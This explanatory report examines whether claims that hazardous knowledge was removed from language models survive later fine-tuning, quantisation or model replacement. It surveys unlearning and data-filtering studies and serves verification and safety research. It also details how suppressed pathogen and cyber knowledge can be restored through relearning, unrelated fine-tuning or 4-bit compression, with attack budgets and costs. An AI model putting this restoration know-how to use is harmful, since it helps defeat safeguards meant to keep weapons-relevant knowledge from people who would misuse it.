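# Keeping capability-removal claims valid when AI models are updated, fine-tuned or replaced

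## What a removal claim says and which model it is about

A removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a named hazardous capability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, because the developer deleted the capability or never let the model learn it. If an outside verifier, such as a government institute or an auditing firm, tests the model and agrees, its finding is a removal verdict. The verdict applies to one fixed set of model weights in the configuration the verifier tested. But developers often retrain their models, sell specialised versions of them and replace them. How far the verdict still applies after such changes depends on how the developer removed the capability and what the verifier tested.

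A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what output it gives for an input. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, but nobody can find a single fact there and delete it, because each fact involves many weights and each weight is involved in many facts. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. The model gets most of its factual knowledge at this stage. In post-training, the developer changes the weights further so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests or reasons better. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. Developers use it in post-training, and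 customers use it to adapt a model to law or medicine.

### Three ways to remove a capability

Many safeguards limit access to a capability without removing it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards that constrain access to a capability from those that remove it after pretraining or prevent it during pretraining. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers constrains access. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a developer who relies on the classifier cannot claim to have removed the capability.

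Unlearning is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that minimises the sum of two terms. The forget term takes hazardous text and pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in the direction that separates a prompt casting the model as a novice from one casting it as an expert. The retain term takes harmless text and penalises any drift from the original activations. RMU, the version that later studies use as a baseline, pushes towards a random direction instead. On Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, but the score on its ordinary virology questions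 halved. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, argue that unlearning tends to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than delete it, because it adjusts the same weights that general knowledge uses. That would explain why the knowledge often returns under later training.

With data filtering, the developer acts earlier, leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A keyword list flags documents with two or more listed terms, and a small classifier then decides which to exclude. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining set. They then compared models of 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The main weakness of filtering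 is labelling, because hazardous passages turn up inside harmless documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so even a small amount of mislabelled hazardous text could matter. Filtering is also slightly imprecise because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges, a classifier selects text by the knowledge it relates to, while the developer would ideally exclude exactly the text that improves a dangerous capability.

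Localise and excise lets the model learn the hazardous material but confines it to designated parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of each layer for the hazardous domain. Text labelled hazardous updates only that share, and the share is switched off for text labelled harmless so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero. Unlabelled hazardous text also mostly updates the designated share, so the method works better than filtering when labels are poor. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead give each sensitive domain its own module, so the developer can get several versions of a model from one training run by switching off different modules.

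Both designs require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start from finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They add new experts, train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects there, cut the new experts out and finish with a light round of RMU. On one Qwen model, removing these experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. The developer keeps the removed experts, so, as *Safin-1.5* (2026) notes, it always has two forms of the model, a full one for authorised users and a public one. A verdict on the public form is no evidence about the full form, even if both have the same product name.

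### The inability argument

Removing a dangerous capability lets a developer make an inability argument, which holds that a model needs fewer safeguards if it cannot do the dangerous thing. Such arguments usually form part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers had until then relied mainly on inability arguments. These arguments are appealing because attackers can use prompts to get past a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the filters around them, but neither can extract knowledge that the model lacks.

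*Safety Cases* (2024) describes an argument that begins with a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, listing the ways people could cause unacceptable harm with the system if it had no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the harmful plans either. The system must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to pass them. These results describe the system only at the time of the test. The argument also needs the premise that the system will keep failing while it learns or while someone modifies it during deployment, and a single capability test does not directly support that premise. Some versions claim much more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which no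 finite set of tests could establish.

Buhl and colleagues expect developers to turn to arguments about safeguards once their systems have significantly more dangerous capabilities. Removal is a way to keep using the inability argument for one domain in a model that is strong everywhere else. The premise about later changes is harder to defend for such a model, because it may need little more than the missing facts to become dangerous, whereas a weak model would have to improve broadly first.

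### WMDP and its limits

Most removal experiments on language models measure success with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but the version now in use is smaller. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because a public test of that would help attackers. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

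That is decent evidence that WMDP tracks more sensitive knowledge of the same sort, but it is not evidence about weapons. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone after unlearning may give a false sense of safety.

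Low scores are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that scores 40% may know nothing about the subject. Yi-34B scored 31% after unlearning, which is worse than always choosing the longest answer. This suggests that unlearning disrupted how the model handles such questions as well as what it knows. To address the problem, they use two harder subsets. One keeps the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others.

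The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models, well above the expert baseline of 60.5% in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The latter also cites earlier studies in which people using models that did well on WMDP had no significant advantage over a control group with only the internet. Those studies show that a high score does not necessarily mean a model helps people cause harm, but they tested models of the GPT-4 generation and don't establish whether today's stronger systems would help. Developers still use the test with this caveat. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results on the chemistry questions and adds that differences in score do not directly establish differences in operational misuse capability.

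### A verdict stated exactly

"This model cannot help with pathogens" is not something anyone can test. What a verifier can establish is narrower: for weights *w* in configuration *c*, no elicitation method in a tested set *E*, within budget *b*, scores above threshold *t* on test *T*. Elicitation here means any way of getting a model to show what it can do, from a well-chosen prompt to fine-tuning. In symbols, the verdict V(*w*, *c*) holds when

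> for every *e* in *E* with cost(*e*) ≤ *b*: *T*(*e*(*w*, *c*)) ≤ *t*

Each letter affects what the claim means. Unlearning passes or fails depending on whether *E* includes fine-tuning. Li and colleagues put plain questions to their unlearned models, trained simple probes to read answers off the activations, and ran an automated jailbreak for 2,500 steps on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. None of this recovered the knowledge, but in an appendix they fine-tuned another unlearned model on cybersecurity text, which restored its performance. The budget *b* also varies widely between studies. Roland and colleagues allow an attacker 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, and call this a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues allow 305 million tokens, some 600 times as much. A developer could truthfully describe a model as "resistant to fine-tuning" after either test.

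If the developer changes the weights to *w′*, V(*w*, *c*) remains true, but it is a statement about *w*. Inferring V(*w′*, *c*) requires a further premise that links the two, for example that the new training could not have raised any relevant score by more than the margin by which *w* passed. The same applies to a change from *c* to *c′*. Reynolds (2026) makes this point about AI evaluation in general in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. He describes each result by its object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, and holds that where any of these differs between the evidence and the claim, the claimant must separately justify the inference from one to the other. An unchanged product name does not justify that inference, and neither does shared ancestry, since distillation or common training data can make two models' results dependent without making the models behave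 alike.

In one case, the verdict on *w* carries over to *w′* without new tests, at least in theory. Suppose *E* contains every fine-tuning run with a budget of up to *b*, including runs in several stages, and the update from *w* to *w′* was a fine-tuning run with budget *u*. An attacker who then uses a budget of *b* − *u* on *w′* has in effect carried out an attack with budget *b* on *w*, which the verdict already covers. The verdict therefore holds for *w′* with the smaller budget *b* − *u*. This rarely helps in practice, because verifiers try only a handful of the runs in *E* and ordinary updates are large. Jin and colleagues, for example, imitate standard post-training with 250 million tokens, 500 times the budget of Roland and colleagues.

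Some proposals write the restriction into the safety case. In a worked example about an invented company, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits the case to one described instance of a system for three months. If the system moves from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, it loses its merge rights until the company validates the updated instance.

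### Where deployed systems change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed systems into three layers.

Changes at the model layer alter *w*. They include post-training, distillation (training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model) and quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory and computation.

Changes at the system layer alter *c*. A provider may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), swap a safety classifier, add tools, or connect retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the prompt. Routing is also part of this layer, although a router that sends a request to a different model changes which weights produce the answer. Retrieval matters most for removal. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers and found that their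 filtered models answered well once the abstract was in the prompt, even though the weights had not changed. They add that the extra danger may be small, because a user with such a search tool could search without the model. Still, a verdict reached without retrieval does not cover the same model with retrieval.

The surface layer is the route a user takes to reach the system. A chatbot and a programming interface under one brand may behave differently, and a provider may substitute another model in the middle of a conversation. Surface changes determine which pair of *w* and *c* a user gets. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks focus on the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer. They call a change silent when the provider does not disclose it for a named version and date. A product name can stay the same through all of these changes.

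### An invented example: A, A.1, A-Med and B

This running example uses invented models. A developer removes pathogen knowledge from model A, and a verifier tests A without retrieval and confirms the claim. The example does not specify the removal method, because how likely the claim is to hold for each later model depends on that method.

| Model | How it comes about | What the verdict on A leaves open |
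|---|---|---|
| A | The verifier tested these weights in this configuration | Whether the result holds with retrieval, other tools or a larger budget |
| A.1 | The developer post-trains A further and serves the result under the same name, without an announcement | Whether the new training brought the knowledge back, and whether anyone outside knows there is something to check |
| A-Med | A medical company fine-tunes A on clinical and biomedical text | Whether training so close to the removed subject restores or replaces what A lacked |
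| B | The developer trains a successor, partly on text from A and partly on text from an older model that still has the knowledge | Whether B learned from the older model, or from the rest of its data, what A does not know |

A.1 and A-Med start from A's weights, so a verifier can at least ask how much the extra training changed those weights. B's only link to the tested model is some of the text it learned from, so the inability argument for B has to start again from B's own training data and tests.

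## How fine-tuning and compression bring back unlearned knowledge

Suppose the developer of model A used unlearning to remove its pathogen knowledge, and the verifier found that A no longer answers questions about pathogens. Unlearning may have deleted the knowledge from the weights, or it may have suppressed it, leaving it in the weights but blocking its expression. A's test results would look the same in either case. The difference appears when somebody trains A further, because suppressed knowledge can come back even if the new data doesn't contain it, whereas deleted knowledge has to be taught again.

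Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of deletion. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after ordinary training and *U* the unlearning procedure. The model learned the answer from its data, so *θ* depends on *Y*. Unlearning has deleted the fact if and only if

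> I(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also hard to see how anyone could compute this quantity for a model with billions of weights, and the common unlearning methods optimise something easier.

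### What unlearning methods optimise

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the shared form of these methods as

> minimise ℓ_f(*θ*; *D*_f) + λ ℓ_r(*θ*; *D*_r)

Here *D*_f is the forget set (text about the subject to remove), *D*_r is the retain set (text about everything else) and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget term ℓ_f.

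The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability π_θ(*y*|*x*) that the model gives to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, so its forget term is

> ℓ_GA(*θ*) = E[ log π_θ(*y*|*x*) ]

where E is the average over the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method never runs out of reasons to push further and often wrecks the model. A variant called gradient difference trains normally on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.

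Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats each text in the forget set as an answer that a human judge has rejected:

> ℓ_NPO(*θ*) = E[ −(2/β) log σ( −β log( π_θ(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) ) ]

Here π_ref is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. If *r* is the ratio of the two probabilities, the expression in square brackets simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β). Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This factor equals 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and shrinks to zero as *r* falls. NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent, but its updates become small once the forget text is much less probable than it was in the original model.

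RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, works on activations instead of probabilities:

> ℓ_RMU(*θ*) = E[ ‖*M*_θ(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² ]

*M*_θ(*x*) stands for the activations at a chosen middle layer, *u* is a random vector and *c* is a scaling constant.

All three terms depend only on what the model does with the forget text, so none of them measures whether the weights still hold a fact. A change that leaves every fact in place but scrambles the computation whenever hazardous text appears would fully meet RMU's objective. It would also incur little penalty from the retain term, whereas removing a fact would incur more because it would disturb the many other facts that share its weights.

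Researchers have since found this kind of blocking inside unlearned models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The researchers tested this by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers instead of letting the models choose a letter from A to D. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge or may only hide it better.

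According to 凤凰网, the blocking took two main forms. In some models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption in the rest of the computation, and these models had the lowest multiple-choice scores. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the answer seems to form in the middle layers before the layers near the output suppress it. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

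Experiments have also recovered personal data and ordinary facts after unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave nonsensical answers about postcodes after unlearning and so got a perfect score for forgetting. Changing how words were chosen from the model's output probabilities recovered 97% of the postcodes without retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that methods that add no new knowledge can recover unlearned facts, often more easily through questions that combine several facts than through direct questions.

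Low scores can also come from general damage to the model. Fan and colleagues gave models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct WMDP questions without the answer options. The original model's answers implied the correct option 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. The two unlearned models had nearly identical multiple-choice scores. The NPO model had largely stopped producing meaningful sentences, so its 2% is not evidence of better forgetting. In multiple choice, it rated all four options about equally low.

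A little calculus shows why later training can undo suppression. Write the weights of A as *θ*_A = *θ*₀ + *δ*, where *θ*₀ are the original weights, with the knowledge in them, and *δ* is the change that unlearning made. Somebody now trains A on new data, in steps of size η that reduce a loss *L*_new. To a first approximation, each step changes the loss on a removed fact by

> Δ*L*_fact ≈ −η ∇*L*_fact(*θ*_A) · ∇*L*_new(*θ*_A)

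If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and every step on the new data also makes the removed fact more likely. In a model that suppresses a fact, the quickest way to make it likely again is to weaken the block. If the block also interferes with how the model processes the new data, training on that data will push toward weakening it too, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect *δ*.

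### Retraining on separable facts

Deeb and Roger point out that fine-tuning a model on the removed facts and measuring how quickly its score recovers can't by itself distinguish suppressed knowledge from new learning. Interpreting the speed of recovery requires a comparison model that never saw the facts, and training one is expensive. They instead use facts that can't be inferred from one another. They unlearn the whole set, split it at random into two parts, *T* and *V*, retrain the model on *T* alone and test it on *V*. Since *T* gives no clue to *V*, any correct answers beyond the guessing rate must come from knowledge that stayed in the weights after unlearning.

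They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts. Only one was hazardous, a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. The harmless stand-ins were the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and the birthdays of invented people, which the model first had to learn. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For the main result, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearning that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They then calculated

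> recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining on *T* ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after retraining on *T*

The recovery rate was at least 88% throughout. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery on four-option questions, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model gets 60% right, for example, a model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the recovery rate would be about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

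The retain term does not seem to be holding the unlearning back. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set fell to the level of guessing, and retraining still brought accuracy on the dates back to a high level, so a developer can badly damage a model without deleting the facts.

That test was run in 2024 on an 8-billion-weight model, with the methods of the time. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) repeats it with one fixed relearning budget on four models and a newer range of methods. On three of the four models, the methods that had looked best before relearning allowed the most recovery. For example, RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and relearning raised it by 28 percentage points. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing, so a small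 recovery is reassuring only if accuracy was low before relearning. In one model that had collapsed altogether, relearning partly repaired general ability but did not specifically restore the removed knowledge.

### Benign relearning

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on part of the removed material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used harmless text instead and called the effect benign relearning. In their main experiment, they applied unlearning to the hazardous biology and cybersecurity material from WMDP in two open models, then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general background from public articles. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. Another language model then graded the models' answers to 70 WMDP questions, which were asked without answer options.

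The original Zephyr-7B model had an average grade of 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09 and NPO to 1. Fine-tuning on the background paragraphs then raised the grades to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08 respectively. The paragraphs could not have supplied the answers by themselves, so the recovery is good evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed, although a grade from a language model is a rougher measure than a count of correct answers.

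Hu and colleagues found the same effect using harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One model had unlearned the biographies of invented authors from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark. After fine-tuning on questions about one of an author's books, it produced the title of another book by that author. A second model had unlearned Harry Potter, but it produced the name Hermione Granger after training on passages that never mention her. Relearning succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often as unlearning continued. More relearning did not always raise the success rate, which eventually dropped again for the invented authors.

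"Benign" describes only the text. Hu and colleagues chose their WMDP background material to match particular test questions, so the experiment shows someone deliberately restoring knowledge they know the developer removed. Such a person doesn't need the weights, because access to a fine-tuning service is enough.

Leaving out text related to the removed subject may not be enough to keep an update safe. In tests with the BLUR benchmark, which sorts fine-tuning data by how closely it relates to the removed topic, the closest data restored the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that finding. The data sets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. With an equal number of steps and the best score from each run, most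 of the advantage of related data disappeared. A model that had unlearned Harry Potter recovered about as much from "lorem ipsum" filler as from passages about Harry Potter.

Yoon and colleagues attribute much of the effect to sentence structure. To measure it, they count the single-character edits *d* that turn one string into another and define

> Sim(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

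where |*s*| is the length of a string, so identical strings score 1. They had a model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, and had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. The other set asked for the full names of different authors in much the same wording, and its similarity was 0.45. The similarly worded questions restored more names under all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing however long the training lasted, while the similarly worded ones needed only a few updates. Their gradients were also closely aligned with those of the removed questions, which is the condition in the approximation above.

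This experiment was careful, but it tested a rather special case. The model had learned about the authors through fine-tuning on thousands of question-and-answer pairs, so its recall of those facts probably depended more on their wording than would recall of a fact about a pathogen that appeared in many forms in the pretraining data. For hazardous knowledge, the study shows that topic matters less than BLUR suggested, but it doesn't establish that sentence structure matters more. Its WMDP measure can also overstate recovery, because it counts overlap in wording with the original model's answers. A model that writes gibberish after unlearning could gain overlap from any training that restores normal prose.

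Still, Deeb and Roger's MMLU results fit the explanation. Their retraining and test questions covered different subjects, but both sets were multiple choice. A developer who screens an update only by topic may therefore miss the data that does the most to restore removed knowledge.

### Unrelated training and deliberate restoration

The developer of A.1 trains for the purpose of the update and isn't trying to recover unlearned knowledge. Fan and colleagues tested this case separately from deliberate restoration. They used twelve methods to unlearn biosecurity text from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned each resulting model either on the forget set or on an unrelated task. The unrelated tasks were solving school mathematics problems, judging whether a film review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, and fine-tuning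 on the forget set weakened it more.

But methods that resisted one kind of training did not necessarily resist the other. NPO and its relatives generally resisted training meant to restore the knowledge better than RMU did, while RMU could resist unrelated training better than NPO. Fan and colleagues then compared the two methods on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

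| State of the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| Then fine-tuned on mathematics problems | 60% | 32% |
| Then fine-tuned on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Then fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 70% | 35% |
| Then fine-tuned on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Or compressed to 4 bits | 36% | 29% |

With NPO, training on sentence pairs restored as much biosecurity knowledge as training on the removed material. Sentence pairs don't teach biosecurity, so the 34 points the model regained must have come almost entirely from knowledge already in its weights. NPO had also damaged this model badly. After unlearning, it solved none of the mathematics problems, while the RMU version solved 90%. Fine-tuning probably repaired this general damage, restoring the hazardous knowledge along with the model's other abilities.

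With RMU, unrelated training moved the score by four points at most. But the same model reached 79% after training on the forget set, so the small change doesn't show that RMU had deleted the knowledge. Some of that 79% may reflect new learning, because the forget set covers the subject, but RMU also failed Deeb and Roger's test, which excludes new learning. RMU and NPO may respond differently to unrelated training because they block answers in different ways. RMU's objective changes the activations for hazardous text only, and training on film reviews would rarely trigger such a block, so it would do little to alter it. The changes that 凤凰网 describes for NPO affect neurons that are active on all text, so almost any training would affect them.

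The fine-tuning on each unrelated task used about 8,000 examples of a single kind, far less data than standard post-training. A score that doesn't change after training on 8,000 film reviews is therefore little evidence of what would happen after a full update. Fan and colleagues also found that most methods designed to withstand later training held up better against both unrelated training and deliberate attempts to restore the removed knowledge.

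### Quantisation

Developers routinely quantise a model before they deploy it. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so over the same range the gaps between 4-bit values are 17 times as wide. Rounding a weight to the nearest of these values can erase a small change. If unlearning moved a weight by *δ*, the gap is *s*, and the original weight was equally likely to lie anywhere within a gap, then the chance that the weight rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning is

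> 1 − |*δ*| / *s*, for |*δ*| < *s*

Suppose unlearning moved each weight by a tenth of the gap between adjacent 4-bit values. After rounding to 4 bits, 90% of the weights would have the same value as they would without unlearning. At 8 bits, the gaps are smaller and the same change spans 1.7 of them, so every weight would still differ. Real quantisation schemes are more complicated, but this shows how compression could bring back knowledge without any training data.

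Fan and colleagues saw this happen with books as a harmless stand-in. In MUSE, a benchmark for removing specific texts, a model trains on a set of books and then has to unlearn them. After NPO, the model's score for knowledge of the books was 2.1 at both full precision and 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. After RMU, the score instead fell with compression, from 24.4 to 8.2. The score on the retain set also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the compression had damaged the model overall.

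Compression did not bring back hazardous knowledge in the same way. The Llama model's WMDP score stayed at 28% at every precision after unlearning with NPO, and compression moved it from 27% to 26% after unlearning with RMU. The Qwen model's score did not rise either. These scores were close to guessing, so a substantial return of knowledge would have been visible. But the results cover only two methods and a multiple-choice test. By the rounding argument, the outcome probably depends on how far a particular unlearning run moved the weights, so 4-bit compression might undo an NPO run that moved them less. Fan and colleagues also tested compression and fine-tuning separately, while a deployed variant may go through both.

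### What this means for A.1 and A-Med

Suppose the verifier's threshold for A was 45% on WMDP and A passed with 36% after NPO. If A behaved like the Qwen model, any one of the three unrelated tasks would have put A.1 over the threshold, at 53% or more. If the developer had used RMU, A.1 would have stayed below the threshold after each task. The verdict on A is therefore more likely to hold for A.1 under some unlearning methods than others, and a verifier who doesn't know the method can't tell which case applies. The developer's assurance that the update contained no text about pathogens would not show that A.1 was still below the threshold. General post-training data also contains many questions and answers, some of them probably in the same format as the questions that A unlearned.

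A-Med is at greater risk because clinical and biomedical text is close to the removed subject. In the most relevant experiment, by Hu and colleagues, harmless background text restored most of the quality of the answers to hazardous questions. They aimed that text at the test questions, which a medical company would have no reason to do, so an ordinary medical corpus might restore less per page. But the company would use far more pages, and some might contain the removed facts. A-Med could then regain some knowledge from A's weights and learn the rest from the new text. The source of the knowledge doesn't affect whether A-Med is dangerous, but it matters for judging whether A's developer really removed anything. If the developer had filtered A's training data instead, A's weights would contain little to bring back, and A-Med would have to learn the subject from its own corpus.

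## What it costs to restore knowledge filtered from the training data

Teaching a filtered model the removed subject takes relevant text, and usually more training than unblocking knowledge a model still has, so filtering tends to last longer than unlearning. Filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not impossible, because the model can still learn. The recovery cost is the data, computation or money needed to bring performance on the subject back to that of a model without removal.

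Let *w*_f be the weights of the filtered model, *w*_u those of a model trained the same way on unfiltered data, and *F*_b(*w*) the weights after fine-tuning with budget *b*. The recovery cost on a test *T* is then

> *R* = min { *b* : *T*(*F*_b(*w*_f)) ≥ *T*(*w*_u) }

The result depends on the test, the fine-tuning data and the skill of whoever does the fine-tuning. A measured value is therefore an upper limit, since someone else may restore the knowledge with less fine-tuning. The definition also requires the unfiltered twin *w*_u. Training one roughly doubles the cost of pretraining, so the figures come from research models, not commercial ones.

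### Why filtered knowledge has to be learned

A perfect filter would meet Deeb and Roger's definition of deletion, because the weights can't depend on a fact if no training text does. Real filters miss some text, and a model can infer some facts from the text that remains, so we need experiments to show how close they come to meeting that definition.

In the clearest test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopaedia articles, and the models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. The circuit-broken models must therefore still have had the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

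In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford made a similar comparison, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to make them poor at medicine but good at biology, then fine-tuned them on medical text. A model that had unlearned medicine with RMU was at first far worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text. Its error then fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

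Filtering's durability advantage over post-training methods depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford tried three ways to filter out medical knowledge. Document filtering drops whole documents. Loss masking keeps the document but doesn't train the model to predict its medical tokens. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering only 1.5 times. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but they report a more than tenfold advantage over post-training methods.

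Part of the difference probably lies in what the filters left behind. Rathi and Radford's document filter removed 18% of their training data, but about 77% of the documents contained medical tokens, so many medical passages stayed in. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a narrower subject with a stricter keyword rule. The two studies also used different tests and different unlearning methods. Timing also affects the result, since filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training. A developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" therefore gives little information about durability unless it also describes the filter.

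### What 305 million tokens cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. In their largest attack, they fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. Maiwald and colleagues later described this as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say only that their models showed substantial resistance up to that point. They didn't test more fine-tuning than this, so their result doesn't establish how much recovery requires, which could be more.

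Either way, the computation is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the attack needed about

> 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 12.6 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues put a single run at close to 10 hours on one H200, a data-centre chip, or about $50. O'Brien and colleagues readily accept that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more for very little.

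O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a larger obstacle than computation. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert effort. That would be hundreds of times the price of the computation. For comparison, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But once somebody publishes a suitable dataset, everyone else can use it for free.

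In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers with false content, hoping that training on it would further reduce filtered models' knowledge. Scores on hazardous biology often rose instead. The models couldn't have learned the true answers from false papers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they became familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Some of the apparent recovery on a multiple-choice test may therefore be better guessing, in which case restoring real knowledge would take more training than the scores suggest.

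### When the prompt supplies the answer

None of this is needed if the user can put the missing information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with paper abstracts. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model's general ability to read a passage and use it.

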